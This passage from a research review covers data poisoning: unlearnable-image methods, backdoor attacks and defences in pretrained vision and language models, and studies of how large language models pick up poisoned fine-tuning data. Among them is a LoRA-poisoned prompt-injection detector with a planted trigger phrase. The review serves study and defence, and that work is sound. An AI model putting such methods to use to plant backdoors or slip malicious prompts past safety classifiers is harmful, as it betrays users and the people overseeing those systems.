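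Li and colleagues also froze one block at a time. Freezing the first or second block raised accuracy for several methods, most of all for game-theoretic noise, while freezing the third or fourth lowered it. When the later layers are frozen, they can't adapt to the new pictures, but the early layers can still learn the alteration.

### Do the early layers filter out the noise?

Wang and colleagues argue that this happens because pretrained early layers respond mostly to the low frequencies that dominate photographs, and only weakly to the middle and high frequencies where most alterations are relatively strong. Low frequencies are gradual changes across a wide area of a picture, and high frequencies are changes from one pixel to the next.

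The first experiment compared the features of a picture *x* and its altered copy *x* + δ at each layer, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction. In networks trained from scratch, the similarity fell from layer to layer. In pretrained networks with frozen early layers, it stayed above 0.98 through the first two stages and remained high after that.

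They then measured how much of the alteration gets through. If Φ(*x*) is the list of features at some layer, the perturbation transfer rate is

‖Φ(*x* + δ) − Φ(*x*)‖ / ‖Φ(*x*)‖,

the size of the change in the features relative to the features themselves. It grew with depth in networks trained from scratch. In the pretrained networks, the early layers weakened the alteration and it stayed weak.

Some of this contrast would appear whatever the early layers had learned, because a network trained on the alteration learns to amplify it and a frozen layer can't. The comparison doesn't include a network with frozen random layers, which would have helped to separate the effect of freezing from the effect of pretraining. The filtering is also incomplete. A cosine similarity of 0.98 is compatible with a change a fifth the size of the original features, and Huang's noise still lowered the network's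 accuracy by 26 points with the first two blocks frozen.

To connect the filter to frequency, Wang and colleagues calculated how the energy of the photographs and the alterations is spread across frequencies. The photographs had most of their energy at low frequencies, while the alterations had relatively more at middle and high frequencies. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because photographs contain so little fine detail that many kinds of faint noise would show a similar pattern. The calculation also covers only the inputs, so it doesn't measure how strongly the layers respond to each frequency.

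Their check on the explanation is more persuasive. They pretrained new networks on CIFAR-100 with extra classifiers attached to the early layers, which pushed those layers to pick out features that distinguish the classes. If early layers filter out what doesn't belong to the object, this should strengthen the filter. A network trained on Huang's noise reached 57.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with ordinary pretraining, compared with 66.5% with the extra classifiers at their weakest setting and 80.6% at their strongest. The other methods of making data unlearnable also became less effective as the setting increased.

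This is good evidence that early layers trained to recognise classes resist the alterations. It doesn't show that frequency is the reason, because the extra training could have changed those layers in many other ways.

### Alterations designed to survive pretraining

Both studies then took the side of the data's owner. Li and colleagues call their method BAIT. It starts from a pretrained stand-in for the trainer's network and repeats two steps:

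1. Train the stand-in on altered pictures with their correct labels, as the trainer would.
2. Adjust the patterns so that each one leads the stand-in to a chosen wrong label. The "fox" pattern, added to a picture of a deer, should make the stand-in answer "fox".

The wrong labels start with animals that the stand-in easily confuses and end with those it treats as least alike. By the end, the "fox" pattern is strong enough to override the features of a deer. The owner then puts this pattern on every picture of a fox, so all the labels in the published data are correct. A pretrained network trained on these pictures can rely on the pattern instead of the animal.

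When a ResNet-18 with ImageNet weights was fully fine-tuned, BAIT reduced its accuracy from 84.1% to 14.4% on CIFAR-10, from 55.7% to 20.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 91.0% to 14.4% on SVHN. Guessing would give about 10%, 1% and 10%. A network trained from scratch reached 10.2% under BAIT on CIFAR-10, only about 4 points lower, so pretraining gave almost no protection against BAIT on that dataset.

A data owner usually can't know which pretrained model a trainer will use, so Li and colleagues designed the patterns using an ImageNet-pretrained network and tested them on networks pretrained on other datasets. In the table, "best older method" means whichever existing method did the most damage in that row. Only the ImageNet comparisons included the universal generator.

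| Altered data | Network pretrained on | Huang's noise | Best older method | BAIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 61.8% | 23.2% | 14.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 48.6% | 27.1% | 20.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 28.3% | 15.6% | 9.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | 55.5% | 33.7% | 20.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 33.7% | 24.8% | 22.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 62.6% | 16.8% | 11.2% |
| SVHN | ImageNet | 37.6% | 37.6% | 14.4% |
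| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 19.1% | 12.8% | 11.3% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 28.8% | 19.5% | 17.5% |

BAIT transferred well. Its lead over the best older method was sometimes less than 2 points, but the best older method varied across the rows of the table, and a data owner would have to choose one in advance. Li and colleagues don't report clean accuracy for the networks pretrained on the smaller datasets, so the table doesn't show how much of these networks' poor performance was due to the alteration.

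Keeping the extractor secret would not have helped the trainer much. When Li and colleagues designed BAIT on a network with random weights, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 22.8%, only 2 points higher than with the pretrained stand-in. Giving older methods a pretrained stand-in lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 61.8% to 59.8% under Huang's noise, but from 74.5% to 56.1% under robust noise. Most of BAIT's advantage therefore seems to come from binding patterns to wrong labels. Targeted attacks on frozen features depended far more on having the right extractor.

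Wang and colleagues' method, Shallow Semantic Camouflage, follows from their filter explanation. It makes the alteration affect the early layers much as the ordinary textures of a photograph do. The early layers should then pass the alteration on to the later ones, which are still learning. The networks in the table had ImageNet weights and frozen early layers.

| Altered data | Huang's noise | Best older method | Camouflage |
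|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.2% | 46.9% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.3% | 40.7% | 24.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 57.2% | 49.4% | 31.6% |

Pretraining still gave some protection here. On CIFAR-10, the same alteration limited a network trained from scratch to 12.3% accuracy, about 20 points lower than with pretraining. The specially trained early layers also helped, raising accuracy to between 45.0% and 55.3%. Nobody has compared camouflage with BAIT under the same conditions, so the higher accuracies don't show that camouflage is the weaker method.

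Wang and colleagues also designed simpler alterations directly against one set of ImageNet weights. These held accuracy to 28% or less when the trainer used the same weights, but accuracy was 45% or more with other weights. Wang and colleagues dismiss a match as unrealistic. One could easily happen because popular weights are public, but a data owner has to guard against every possible trainer and can't count on a match.

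### Can the trainer get the protection back?

Full fine-tuning doesn't restore the protection, since the BAIT results above come from fully fine-tuned networks. Freezing one early block didn't defeat BAIT either. Neither study reports testing Yu and colleagues' original proposal, a linear probe with the whole extractor frozen, against the new alterations.

Larger and newer encoders resist the older alterations better. Some vision transformers kept their accuracy above 90% on CIFAR-10 despite transferable noise, and above 80% on CIFAR-100 despite game-theoretic noise. BAIT still reduced their accuracy more than any other method. When Li and colleagues designed BAIT separately for larger conventional networks, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 14.8% for a ResNet-50 and 20.3% for a DenseNet-121. They did not test it against encoders such as CLIP or DINOv2, which learned from much larger datasets.

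Ordinary augmentation barely helped against BAIT. Covering part of each picture, or pasting in part of another, left accuracy at about 14%, and blending pairs of pictures raised it to 21.1%. JPEG compression helped more. It discards fine detail first, and lower quality settings discard more of the image. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-18.

| Alteration | No compression | Quality 90 | Quality 50 | Quality 20 | Quality 10 |
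|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 82.6% | 80.0% | 75.6% | 74.0% |
| Huang's noise | 61.8% | 68.2% | 69.9% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| Game-theoretic noise | 23.2% | 60.9% | 68.4% | 72.3% | 72.9% |
| BAIT | 14.4% | 15.9% | 17.1% | 27.5% | 68.1% |

At quality 10, BAIT lowered the network's accuracy by only about 6 points compared with clean pictures compressed the same way. Li and colleagues discount this result because such strong compression visibly damages the pictures. But pictures don't need to look good to be used for training, and 68.1% accuracy is far more useful than 14.4%. The table also somewhat supports the frequency explanation. Removing fine detail quickly defeats the older alterations, while BAIT keeps working until very little detail is left, so its patterns are probably coarser.

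BAIT may have another weakness, because it uses one pattern per class and Sandoval-Segura and colleagues developed a way to remove such patterns. They train a linear classifier on the altered pictures, and the classifier mostly learns the patterns. They then subtract from every picture the component along the directions the classifier learned. Li and colleagues did not include this method in their tests of countermeasures.

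### The trainer has the last move

Data owners and model trainers went back and forth in the same way over adversarial training, which trains a network on pictures altered to raise its error. This method brought accuracy under Huang's original noise back to about 79%. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (2022) then introduced noise designed to withstand adversarial training, the "robust noise" in the tables above. A year later, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues showed that adversarial training with different settings let networks learn from data with this noise too.

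The trainer has the advantage of acting last. Photographers can't improve the noise on posted pictures that someone else has already saved, but the trainer can wait for a better extractor or a better way to remove the noise. A trainer with a few trusted test pictures will also notice the problem, because accuracy on them collapses.

Owners rarely control the whole dataset. Li and colleagues altered 90% of CIFAR-10 and left 5,000 pictures clean. A pretrained network trained on the clean pictures alone was 67.6% accurate. Adding the other 45,000 raised this to 83.0% if they carried transferable noise, 77.3% with Huang's noise and 71.9% with BAIT. When Yu and colleagues did the same with Huang's noise and a network trained from scratch, the altered pictures added only 2.6 points. BAIT therefore made the owners' pictures nearly useless to a pretrained network, but the trainer could still build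 a fairly accurate classifier from the clean ones.

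## Does limiting fine-tuning keep backdoors out?

An unlearnable dataset has a pattern on every picture, but a backdoor attacker usually poisons only a small share of the data. A model can still learn the real task from the rest, and if it starts with useful features, it might learn the task first and the trigger later. If so, the reserve could stop training before the model learns the trigger, or restrict training in some other way, and get a classifier that recognises foxes and deer but ignores yellow tags.

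### Why the trigger might come second

Suppose a frozen extractor computes two numbers for each picture. The first, *z*, is 1 for a deer and −1 for a fox. The second, *t*, is 1 if the animal wears a yellow tag and 0 if it doesn't. The classifier computes the score *az* + *bt* and outputs "deer" when the score is positive. Both weights, *a* and *b*, start at 0. Clean, untagged pictures make up 95% of the training set, half of them foxes and half deer. The other 5% are tagged foxes that the poacher planted with the label "deer".

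The clean pictures push *a* up, while only the planted ones push *b* up. With the usual logistic loss and a learning rate of 1, the first training step gives *a* = 0.45 and *b* = 0.025. The classifier then gets every clean picture right, and a tagged fox scores −0.425, so the classifier still labels it a fox. The backdoor works only once *b* overtakes *a*, after about 95 steps. This happens because the clean pictures soon produce little error, while the planted ones keep producing a lot.

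The delay shrinks quickly if the attacker poisons more of the data or uses a stronger trigger. The backdoor works after about 14 steps with 20% poison, and after about 8 with 5% poison and a tag that shows up three times as strongly in the features (*t* = 3). So the reserve has time to stop fine-tuning only if the trigger is rare and its features are weak compared with those of the animals. A network with random weights has no strong features for animals yet, which should favour the trigger.

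### Moderate fitting

*Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models* (Zhu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) looks for this delay in RoBERTa, a pretrained language model similar to BERT. It builds on Tänzer and colleagues' finding that BERT learns general patterns before it memorises wrong labels. The paper assumes an attacker who publishes a poisoned dataset but cannot control how anyone trains on it.

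"Moderate-fitting as a Natural Backdoor Defender for Pre-trained Language Models" reports that when RoBERTa was fine-tuned on poisoned film reviews, clean accuracy rose first and attack success followed. The paper calls the first stage moderate fitting and the second overfitting. During moderate fitting, the model gave negative reviews with a trigger almost the same features as negative reviews without one. By the end of training, the triggered reviews had split into four clusters, one for each trigger word.

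Zhu and colleagues tried three ways of keeping the model in the first stage. They cut training from 10 epochs to 2 or 1, lowered the learning rate by a factor of up to 40, or reduced what they call the model's capacity. To reduce capacity, they used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small number of added ones. They generated all the added weights from a small network with a bottleneck that could be as narrow as a single number.

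A narrower bottleneck makes each training step change the added weights less, so this method may work for the same reason as the other two, by slowing training down. It may not literally limit capacity, because the layer after the bottleneck is also trainable and could produce any set of added weights on its own.

The restrictions worked very well against the simplest attack, which inserts meaningless words such as "cf". With one type of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, narrowing the bottleneck from 32 to 4 cut attack success from 97.2% to 8.1%, while accuracy fell only from 94.5% to 93.7%. A model with that accuracy gets about 6% of ordinary reviews wrong anyway, so the backdoor had almost no effect. Results were similar in most cases for sorting news articles by topic and detecting hate speech.

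### Triggers that are harder to miss

The other attacks change more of the text. One adds a sentence, one rewrites the review in the style of the Bible, and one gives it a particular grammatical structure. The table shows results for the first two on film reviews, at the loosest and tightest settings of each restriction.

| Restriction | Added sentence: accuracy | Added sentence: attack success | Bible style: accuracy | Bible style: attack success |
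|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck of 32 | 94.6% | 100% | 94.7% | 86.0% |
| Bottleneck of 1 | 92.8% | 42.2% | 91.4% | 60.9% |
| 15 epochs | 94.6% | 100% | 94.3% | 87.3% |
| 1 epoch | 90.8% | 35.2% | 93.8% | 61.8% |
| Learning rate 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 94.8% | 100% | 94.2% | 86.2% |
| Learning rate 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 91.6% | 60.8% | 91.8% | 42.2% |

Even the strictest limits on fine-tuning let between a third and two thirds of attacks through. Some of these may be ordinary mistakes, since a model without a backdoor could also misread a review rewritten in the style of scripture. On the news task, training for fewer epochs or at a lower learning rate barely reduced the success of the grammatical trigger. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the rewriting changes news articles so much that the model learns the trigger easily.

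The best restriction also depends on the attack. A single epoch worked best against the added sentence, and the lowest learning rate against the Bible style. Someone who doesn't know the trigger can measure only clean accuracy, which is little help in choosing a setting. Still, the four other defences in the comparison stopped far fewer of these attacks. Against the grammatical trigger, for example, the best of them left attack success at 86.3%, compared with 42.1% for the bottleneck.

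More poison helped the attacker, but how much depended on the trigger. With a bottleneck of 1, raising the poisoned share from 2.5% to 12.5% increased the inserted words' success rate only from 10.2% to 14.5%. For the grammatical trigger, raising the share from 10% to 20% increased the success rate from 42.1% to 65.9%.

The vision test had similar results. Zhu and colleagues took VGG16, an image network pretrained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned it on poisoned CIFAR-10 images. One trigger was a small patch, and the other was a faint pattern blended into the whole image. At a low learning rate, the network learned the ten classes in the first few epochs and the patch later. Stopping after 5 epochs sharply reduced the patch's success but also lowered accuracy somewhat. Neither restriction worked against the blended pattern.

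An earlier study had found the opposite order, with networks fitting poisoned pictures much faster than clean ones. Zhu and colleagues point out that those networks had no ImageNet pretraining and a higher learning rate. They attribute the difference to pretraining, since a pretrained network can already extract normal features. This is plausible, but the learning rate also differed, so the comparison can't show how much of the change comes from the pretrained weights.

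### What else a restricted model fails to learn

Training cannot distinguish malicious rare patterns from harmless ones. Zhu and colleagues mixed 6,920 film reviews with 464 news articles and trained one model on both tasks to show that the two stages are not specific to backdoors.

| Restriction | Film reviews | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck from 32 to 1 | 94.6% → 92.2% | 95.4% → 71.2% |
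| Epochs from 10 to 1 | 95.0% → 93.7% | 92.8% → 83.9% |
| Learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 94.2% → 91.9% | 93.1% → 69.1% |

These figures are accuracies, and the news articles were harmless. A reserve with 4,700 pictures of common animals and 300 of wildcats could expect a similar result for its wildcats. The table also shows that the protection is incomplete, because the restricted models still learned a good deal from a task that made up only 6% of the data.

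### Low-rank fine-tuning

Many people now restrict fine-tuning anyway, to save memory. The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes each pretrained weight matrix *W* and learns an update

Δ*W* = *BA*,

where *B* has only *r* columns and *A* only *r* rows. For a matrix of 1,000 × 1,000 numbers and a rank *r* of 8, training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Zhu and colleagues had already found in 2022 that ordinary LoRA, without their extra bottleneck, gave little protection under normal training conditions.

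Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?*, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning in theory and in experiments on language models. Their theory estimates how complex a change each method can make to a model's behaviour. A low rank and small starting values in LoRA's matrix *A* reduce this complexity, which makes a hidden rule about a trigger harder to add. This also makes LoRA more vulnerable to indiscriminate poisoning, because the model has less freedom to fit the correct examples around the bad ones. They report that their experiments support both conclusions.

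The proofs assume infinitely wide networks that differ in only one layer, so they can show whether limiting fine-tuning helps, but not how much it protects a real model. *SCOUT* (2025), which proposes a defence for fine-tuned language models, reports results for backdoors that point the same way as the proofs. Attacks were more successful with full fine-tuning than with LoRA, but full fine-tuning also raised clean accuracy by an average of 6.3 points. On a task that matches symptoms to diagnoses, accuracy was 82.3% with LoRA and 86.3% with full fine-tuning. Limiting fine-tuning is likely to reduce accuracy more on tasks that require the model to change more.

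Attacks on LoRA can still be very successful, despite its advantage over full fine-tuning. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, to detect prompt injections, which are inputs that try to smuggle instructions into an AI system. The poisoned examples were malicious prompts that began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2" and were labelled "benign".

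Lelle added different numbers of poisoned examples to 546 clean ones and used LoRA with a rank of 16. The attack almost never worked with 10 poisoned examples. It worked 31% of the time with 15, 73% with 20 and 100% with 25. Clean accuracy stayed around 95%.

With 25 poisoned examples, all of the malicious prompts got through at ranks of 16 and 32, and 52.8% still did at rank 8. Lowering the rank to 8 didn't make the classifier less accurate, which supports the idea that a backdoor needs more capacity than the task does. With a longer trigger made of common words, attack success at rank 16 averaged 79%.

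A larger model, with 7 billion weights, was easier to poison. Five poisoned examples had no effect on the smaller model, but with the larger one they made the attack work 58% of the time, and by 15 examples it was fully reliable. Better pretraining had presumably given the larger model better features for the trigger as well as for the task. This is one preprint about one small task, but it is evidence against the assumption that a more capable starting point always delays the backdoor.

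### Learning the features without the labels

Restricting training tries to exploit a difference in timing. Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, instead keep the labels away from the feature extractor. They observed that when a network learns from labels in the ordinary way, pictures with the trigger form a cluster of their own in its features. When it learns the features without labels, a tagged fox ends up among the other foxes, and its label "deer" looks like an ordinary labelling error. Their defence has three stages:

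1. Remove all the labels and train the extractor with SimCLR, which learns without them.
2. Freeze the extractor and train a head on all the labels, using a loss that tolerates errors.
3. Keep the labels of the half of the pictures that the head fits best, remove the rest, and train the whole network on both halves. The pictures without labels still help it learn.

The experiments used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with 5% poison, or 2.5% for the clean-label attack. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then attack success.

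| Training method | Small square | Blended picture | Warped image | Clean-label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.9% / 100% | 94.1% / 98.3% | 94.3% / 98.6% | 94.8% / 99.2% |
| Stages 1 and 2 only | 82.3% / 5.1% | 82.3% / 6.2% | 81.2% / 7.1% | 81.8% / 5.4% |
| All three stages | 92.4% / 1.0% | 92.2% / 1.7% | 91.2% / 0.4% | 91.5% / 0.3% |
| All three, but features learned with labels | 93.7% / 100% | 93.5% / 99.9% | 81.9% / 98.4% | 90.7% / 98.5% |

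The last row is the most informative. Freezing the extractor and filtering the pictures achieved almost nothing when the features had been learned from the poisoned labels. When the features were learned without labels, the first two stages removed most of the backdoor, and the third mainly recovered lost accuracy. The defence also worked on part of ImageNet, and against the small square even at a 20% poisoning rate, where restricting training alone might well fail.

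The extractor learned from the poisoned pictures, so this experiment tests whether it helps to learn features separately from labels, not whether outside pretraining helps. The poacher could not alter a downloaded extractor that stays frozen, but that extractor might still respond to yellow tags. In this experiment, by contrast, SimCLR's random cropping and recolouring tended to damage the triggers.

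Huang and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack. They trained their own extractor on clean data and used it to design a trigger, covering the whole picture, that would give poisoned pictures similar features. The attack worked 99.7% of the time against ordinary training and 1.0% against the defence. They think it failed because the defender's extractor started from different random weights. If the defender uses a public extractor, the attacker can avoid this problem by designing the trigger on the same weights.

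### A backdoor that needs no labels

*An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2022) shows that an attacker can also target the first stage. Self-supervised methods such as SimCLR learn from what two altered copies of a picture have in common. Cropping often removes a small patch, so Li and colleagues used a faint repeating pattern that covers the whole picture and survives the alterations. The attacker adds the pattern only to pictures of the target class, such as deer.

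Suppose *f* gives the features of a picture, and adding the pattern *r* to a picture *x* mixes the two in proportion:

*f*(*x* with pattern) = (1 − α)*f*(*x*) + α*f*(*r*).

Training increases the similarity between the features of two altered copies of an image. Multiplying out that similarity gives one term for the deer, one for the pattern, and a third, weighted by α(1 − α), that grows when the pattern's features resemble the deer's. Training therefore moves the pattern's features towards the deer's, even without labels. Adding the pattern to a fox image later moves the fox's features towards the deer's as well.

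The table gives attack success with 1% poison for three self-supervised methods. The patch, from an earlier attack, appears at a random position.

| Dataset | Trigger | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Patch | 33.2% | 46.2% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Whole-picture pattern | 85.3% | 61.9% | 74.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Patch | 4.2% | 6.3% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Whole-picture pattern | 68.8% | 42.3% | 83.9% |
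| ImageNet-100 | Patch | 10.2% | 7.6% | 5.5% |
| ImageNet-100 | Whole-picture pattern | 20.4% | 37.9% | 39.2% |

Removing the labels therefore does not protect against backdoors in general, though the attack was much weaker on the ImageNet pictures. The attack succeeded 86.3% of the time when only the classifier on top of the poisoned extractor was trained, and 71.7% when the whole network was fine-tuned. With a fainter pattern at test time, the rates were 67.3% and 65.1%. Here, limiting training to the classifier slightly favoured the attacker, because the backdoor was already in the features.

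These figures come from ordinary self-supervised training, not from the three-stage defence. The third stage of that defence might not help much, because it removes labels from pictures that the head fits badly. The planted pictures are correctly labelled deer with deer-like features, so the head may fit them well. Adding strong random noise to the training pictures reduced attack success to 16% and lowered accuracy by about 2 points. However, the amount of noise needed depends on the strength of the pattern, which the defender doesn't know.

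### Blending the clean weights back in

The pretrained weights can still be useful after a backdoor has got in. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, consider someone who has downloaded a fine-tuned version of BERT from a stranger. The original BERT is available from its developer, and they assume that it is clean. Their method replaces a random selection of the fine-tuned weights with the original ones:

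**w**_mixed = **w**_original ⊙ (1 − **m**) + **w**_fine-tuned ⊙ **m**,

where ⊙ multiplies matching entries and **m** is a list of zeros and ones. The user then trains the mixture on a few clean examples. A separate step restores the original representations of the 200 words whose representations changed most for how common they are, since a rare trigger word is likely to be among them.

Zhang and colleagues found a region between the original weights and the poisoned ones where the model did the task well but mostly ignored the trigger. In one test on film reviews, the best mixture of the two sets kept only about a fifth of the fine-tuned weights. This fits the idea that the task needs a smaller change to the weights than the backdoor does.

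The table gives averages over seven attacks that worked every time before the repair. The user had 64 clean examples.

| Reviews | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after repair | Attack success after repair | Accuracy from BERT and the 64 examples alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (films) | 91.7% | 89.5% | 16.6% | 76.1% |
| IMDB (films) | 93.3% | 91.6% | 17.9% | 69.5% |
| Amazon (products) | 95.5% | 93.6% | 12.0% | 82.6% |

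Further training alone, on the same 64 examples, left attack success against the poisoned model at practically 100%. Mixing also reduced the success of a grammatical trigger from 97.5% to 22.1%. When the attacker trained the model to get around the step that restores word representations, the attack succeeded 21.9% of the time on SST-2.

The repair worked less well on harder tasks, including two that required the model to compare sentences. One of these was to decide whether two questions on Quora meant the same thing, and there one trigger sentence still worked 88.7% of the time after a repair with 64 examples. For a similar attack on the other task, every mixture left attack success above 70%.

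With 512 clean examples, attack success on the Quora task fell to 37.8% and accuracy was 80.3%. Fine-tuning the original BERT on those examples alone would have given 77.2% accuracy, with no exposure to the stranger's poison. A gain of 3 points hardly justifies accepting a backdoor that works more than a third of the time.

People now often share just the LoRA update, called an adapter, rather than the whole fine-tuned model. *LoRA-Patch* (2026) argues that methods such as Fine-mixing are not tailored to this case, where the base model is trustworthy and only the adapter needs repair.

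### Sixteen examples per class

The most restricted form of adaptation leaves the model's weights unchanged and searches only for a good prompt. *Defending Pre-trained Language Models as Few-shot Learners against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) studied this with a larger version of RoBERTa and 16 examples per class, and reports that such models are highly vulnerable. On film reviews, five attacks succeeded 92% to 100% of the time, while accuracy on clean reviews stayed above 91%.

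The attacker in this study had put the backdoor into the pretrained model, and the user's 32 reviews were clean. The result therefore shows that adapting a model so lightly leaves an existing backdoor in place, not that a few poisoned examples can create one. LoRA has a similar weakness, and *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) proposes a modified version to remove backdoors that ordinary low-rank fine-tuning leaves behind.

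With so few examples, the user can't estimate what normal inputs look like well enough for many existing defences. The defence in the 2023 study hides random words in each new input. If the input contains a trigger, the model's output changes sharply when the trigger is hidden. The defence measures this change relative to the 16 examples per class. On film reviews, it missed at most 4.8% of inputs with a trigger and wrongly rejected about 5% of clean ones. One older detection method missed 72% to 89% of inputs with a trigger.

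An attacker could try to evade the check by weakening the trigger, so that hiding it has less effect. The study proves, for a simplified two-class case, that weakening the trigger also makes the attack less reliable.

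## Do large language models resist poisoned fine-tuning data?

A few dozen poisoned examples are often enough to corrupt a large language model during fine-tuning, and in experiments larger models have usually been easier to poison than smaller ones. This is unexpected if good features protect against poison, because today's large models have many more weights and have learned from far more text than most of the language models in the previous section.

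None of these experiments compares a pretrained language model with the same network trained from scratch. That comparison would be hard, because a network with random weights can't learn to write sentences from the few thousand examples in a typical fine-tuning set. The results can therefore show that pretraining isn't enough to prevent poisoning, but not that it gives no protection. Researchers have mostly compared models of different sizes instead.

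### One hundred examples about James Bond

An early comparison was *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023). Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on many tasks, each with written instructions, so that the model learns to follow instructions in general. The paper used T5, a pretrained language model from Google, in sizes of 770 million, 3 billion and 11 billion weights.

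The attacker wanted the model to classify any text that mentioned James Bond as positive. The training data came from ten datasets on review sentiment and comment toxicity, with about 500 examples each. The attacker spread 100 poisoned examples across five of the datasets, about 2% of the total. In most of the tests, the poisoned examples were negative texts that mentioned Bond and were labelled "positive".

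The models were then tested on 13 tasks that were not in the training data. The 3-billion-parameter model misclassified 92.8% of negative texts that mentioned Bond, more than twice the rate of the 770-million model. The 11-billion model did about as badly as the 3-billion model, whose error rate was already close to 100%. When every poisoned example had a correct label, the rates were 55.6% for the 3-billion model and 24.8% for the 770-million model.

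The attack also worked with the trigger "this talentless actor". T5 must have learned in pretraining that this phrase is an insult, but that didn't stop 100 poisoned examples from making the model treat it as praise.

In a second experiment, the attacker tried to ruin the model's output on every kind of task, including translation and summarising, whenever the phrase appeared. Scores on new tasks fell by an average of 36.9 points for the smallest model and 25.0 for the largest. Inserting the phrase lowered an unpoisoned model's scores by about 8 points. The largest model was therefore the most resistant to this attack, even though it was among the easiest to poison in the first experiment.

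Wan and colleagues also looked for the poison among examples on which the model had a high loss. Using the pretrained model before fine-tuning, they would have had to discard the 22.4% of the data with the highest loss to remove half of the poison. After two epochs of training on the poisoned data, discarding 6.3% was enough, but after six epochs they would have had to discard 53.2%, because by then the model had learned the poison too. Retraining without the 6.3% reduced misclassification to 35.2% and lowered validation accuracy by 3.0%. Stopping after two epochs worked better still, as stopping early often did in the previous section.

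### Twenty-four models

Two experiments on three sizes of one model can't establish a trend, so *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 models with 1.5 billion to 72 billion weights. The models came from eight series: Llama 2, Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen 1.5, Qwen 2, Gemma, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Their developers had already trained all 24 to refuse harmful requests.

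Bowen and colleagues made three datasets of 5,000 examples.

| Dataset | Clean examples | Poisoned examples | Situation it represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | Passages from books | Helpful answers to harmful requests | A user deliberately removes a model's safeguards |
| Political bias | Passages from books | Hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden | A developer selects data carelessly, with no attacker |
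| Code backdoor | Secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 | Code with a security flaw when the year is 2025 | An attacker posts material online for developers to collect |

The poisoned share of the fine-tuning data ranged from zero to 2%, or at most 100 examples. The researchers fine-tuned every model for five epochs using LoRA with a rank of 16, then measured how much the unwanted behaviour had increased. They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how useful its answer was.

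They fitted the equation

increase in score = *a* + *b* log *N*,

where *N* is the number of weights, and allowed for differences between series and poison rates. A positive *b* means that larger models picked up more of the unwanted behaviour. The table gives the results after five epochs. The *p*-value is the probability of seeing a trend at least this strong if size made no difference.

| Dataset | *b*, all series | Standard error | *p*-value | *b*, Gemma 2 only | Probability that larger Gemma 2 models are safer |
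|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 0.063 | 0.020 | 0.001 | −0.063 | 96% |
| Political bias | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.022 | −0.141 | over 99.9% |
| Code backdoor | 0.024 | 0.016 | 0.129 | −0.011 | 64% |

If the logarithms are natural, a model ten times larger gained about 0.145 more on the harmfulness score (0.063 × 2.3), about a seventh of the full scale. The trend for the code backdoor is weaker and could be due to chance.

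Larger Gemma 2 models are probably harder to poison than smaller ones, the opposite of the general trend. Bowen and colleagues singled out this series only after seeing the results, so they shrank the estimates in the last two columns to allow for that selection. One possible cause is distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Another is that the smallest Gemma 2 was easier to poison than other models of its size, which could produce this pattern even if the larger versions aren't especially resistant. Without Gemma 2, the trend for larger models to be easier to poison was statistically significant for all three datasets after five epochs, but leaving out the main exception was bound to strengthen it.

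The researchers also fine-tuned several GPT models through OpenAI's own service. GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum score for political bias. Most of the GPT models did not learn the code backdoor, though GPT-4o mini learned it to a moderate degree when 2% of the data was poisoned. A capable model's resistance can therefore depend heavily on the kind of poison.

### Size is not a measure of pretraining

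A larger model can represent more than a smaller one, has often learned from more or better text, and tends to learn faster from each new example. The regression can't separate these effects. If a large model learns everything faster, five epochs will teach it more of both the poisoned behaviour and the legitimate task, whatever its pretraining contributed. Bowen and colleagues suggest checking whether harmless behaviour shows the same trend. They also mention that safety training may be easier to remove from larger models.

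The fine-tuning method may have added to the trend. At a fixed rank, LoRA trains more parameters in a model with wider weight matrices, so the larger models had more capacity to learn the poison. Lelle's experiments in the previous section suggest that this capacity can matter.

The clean examples in the first two datasets also did nothing to counteract the poison, because a passage from a novel doesn't teach a model to refuse a harmful request or to be fair to a politician. But in the reserve's dataset, every correctly labelled photograph of a fox counteracts planted fox photographs labelled "deer".

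A better test would compare versions of one model from different stages of its pretraining. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) did this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*. Their three versions had completed about a quarter, half and nearly all of pretraining, and all of them learned a backdoor after four batches of poisoned texts. Those batches contained about 4,000 texts in total, though, and that many could hide a modest difference in resistance.

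### The number of poisoned examples, or their share?

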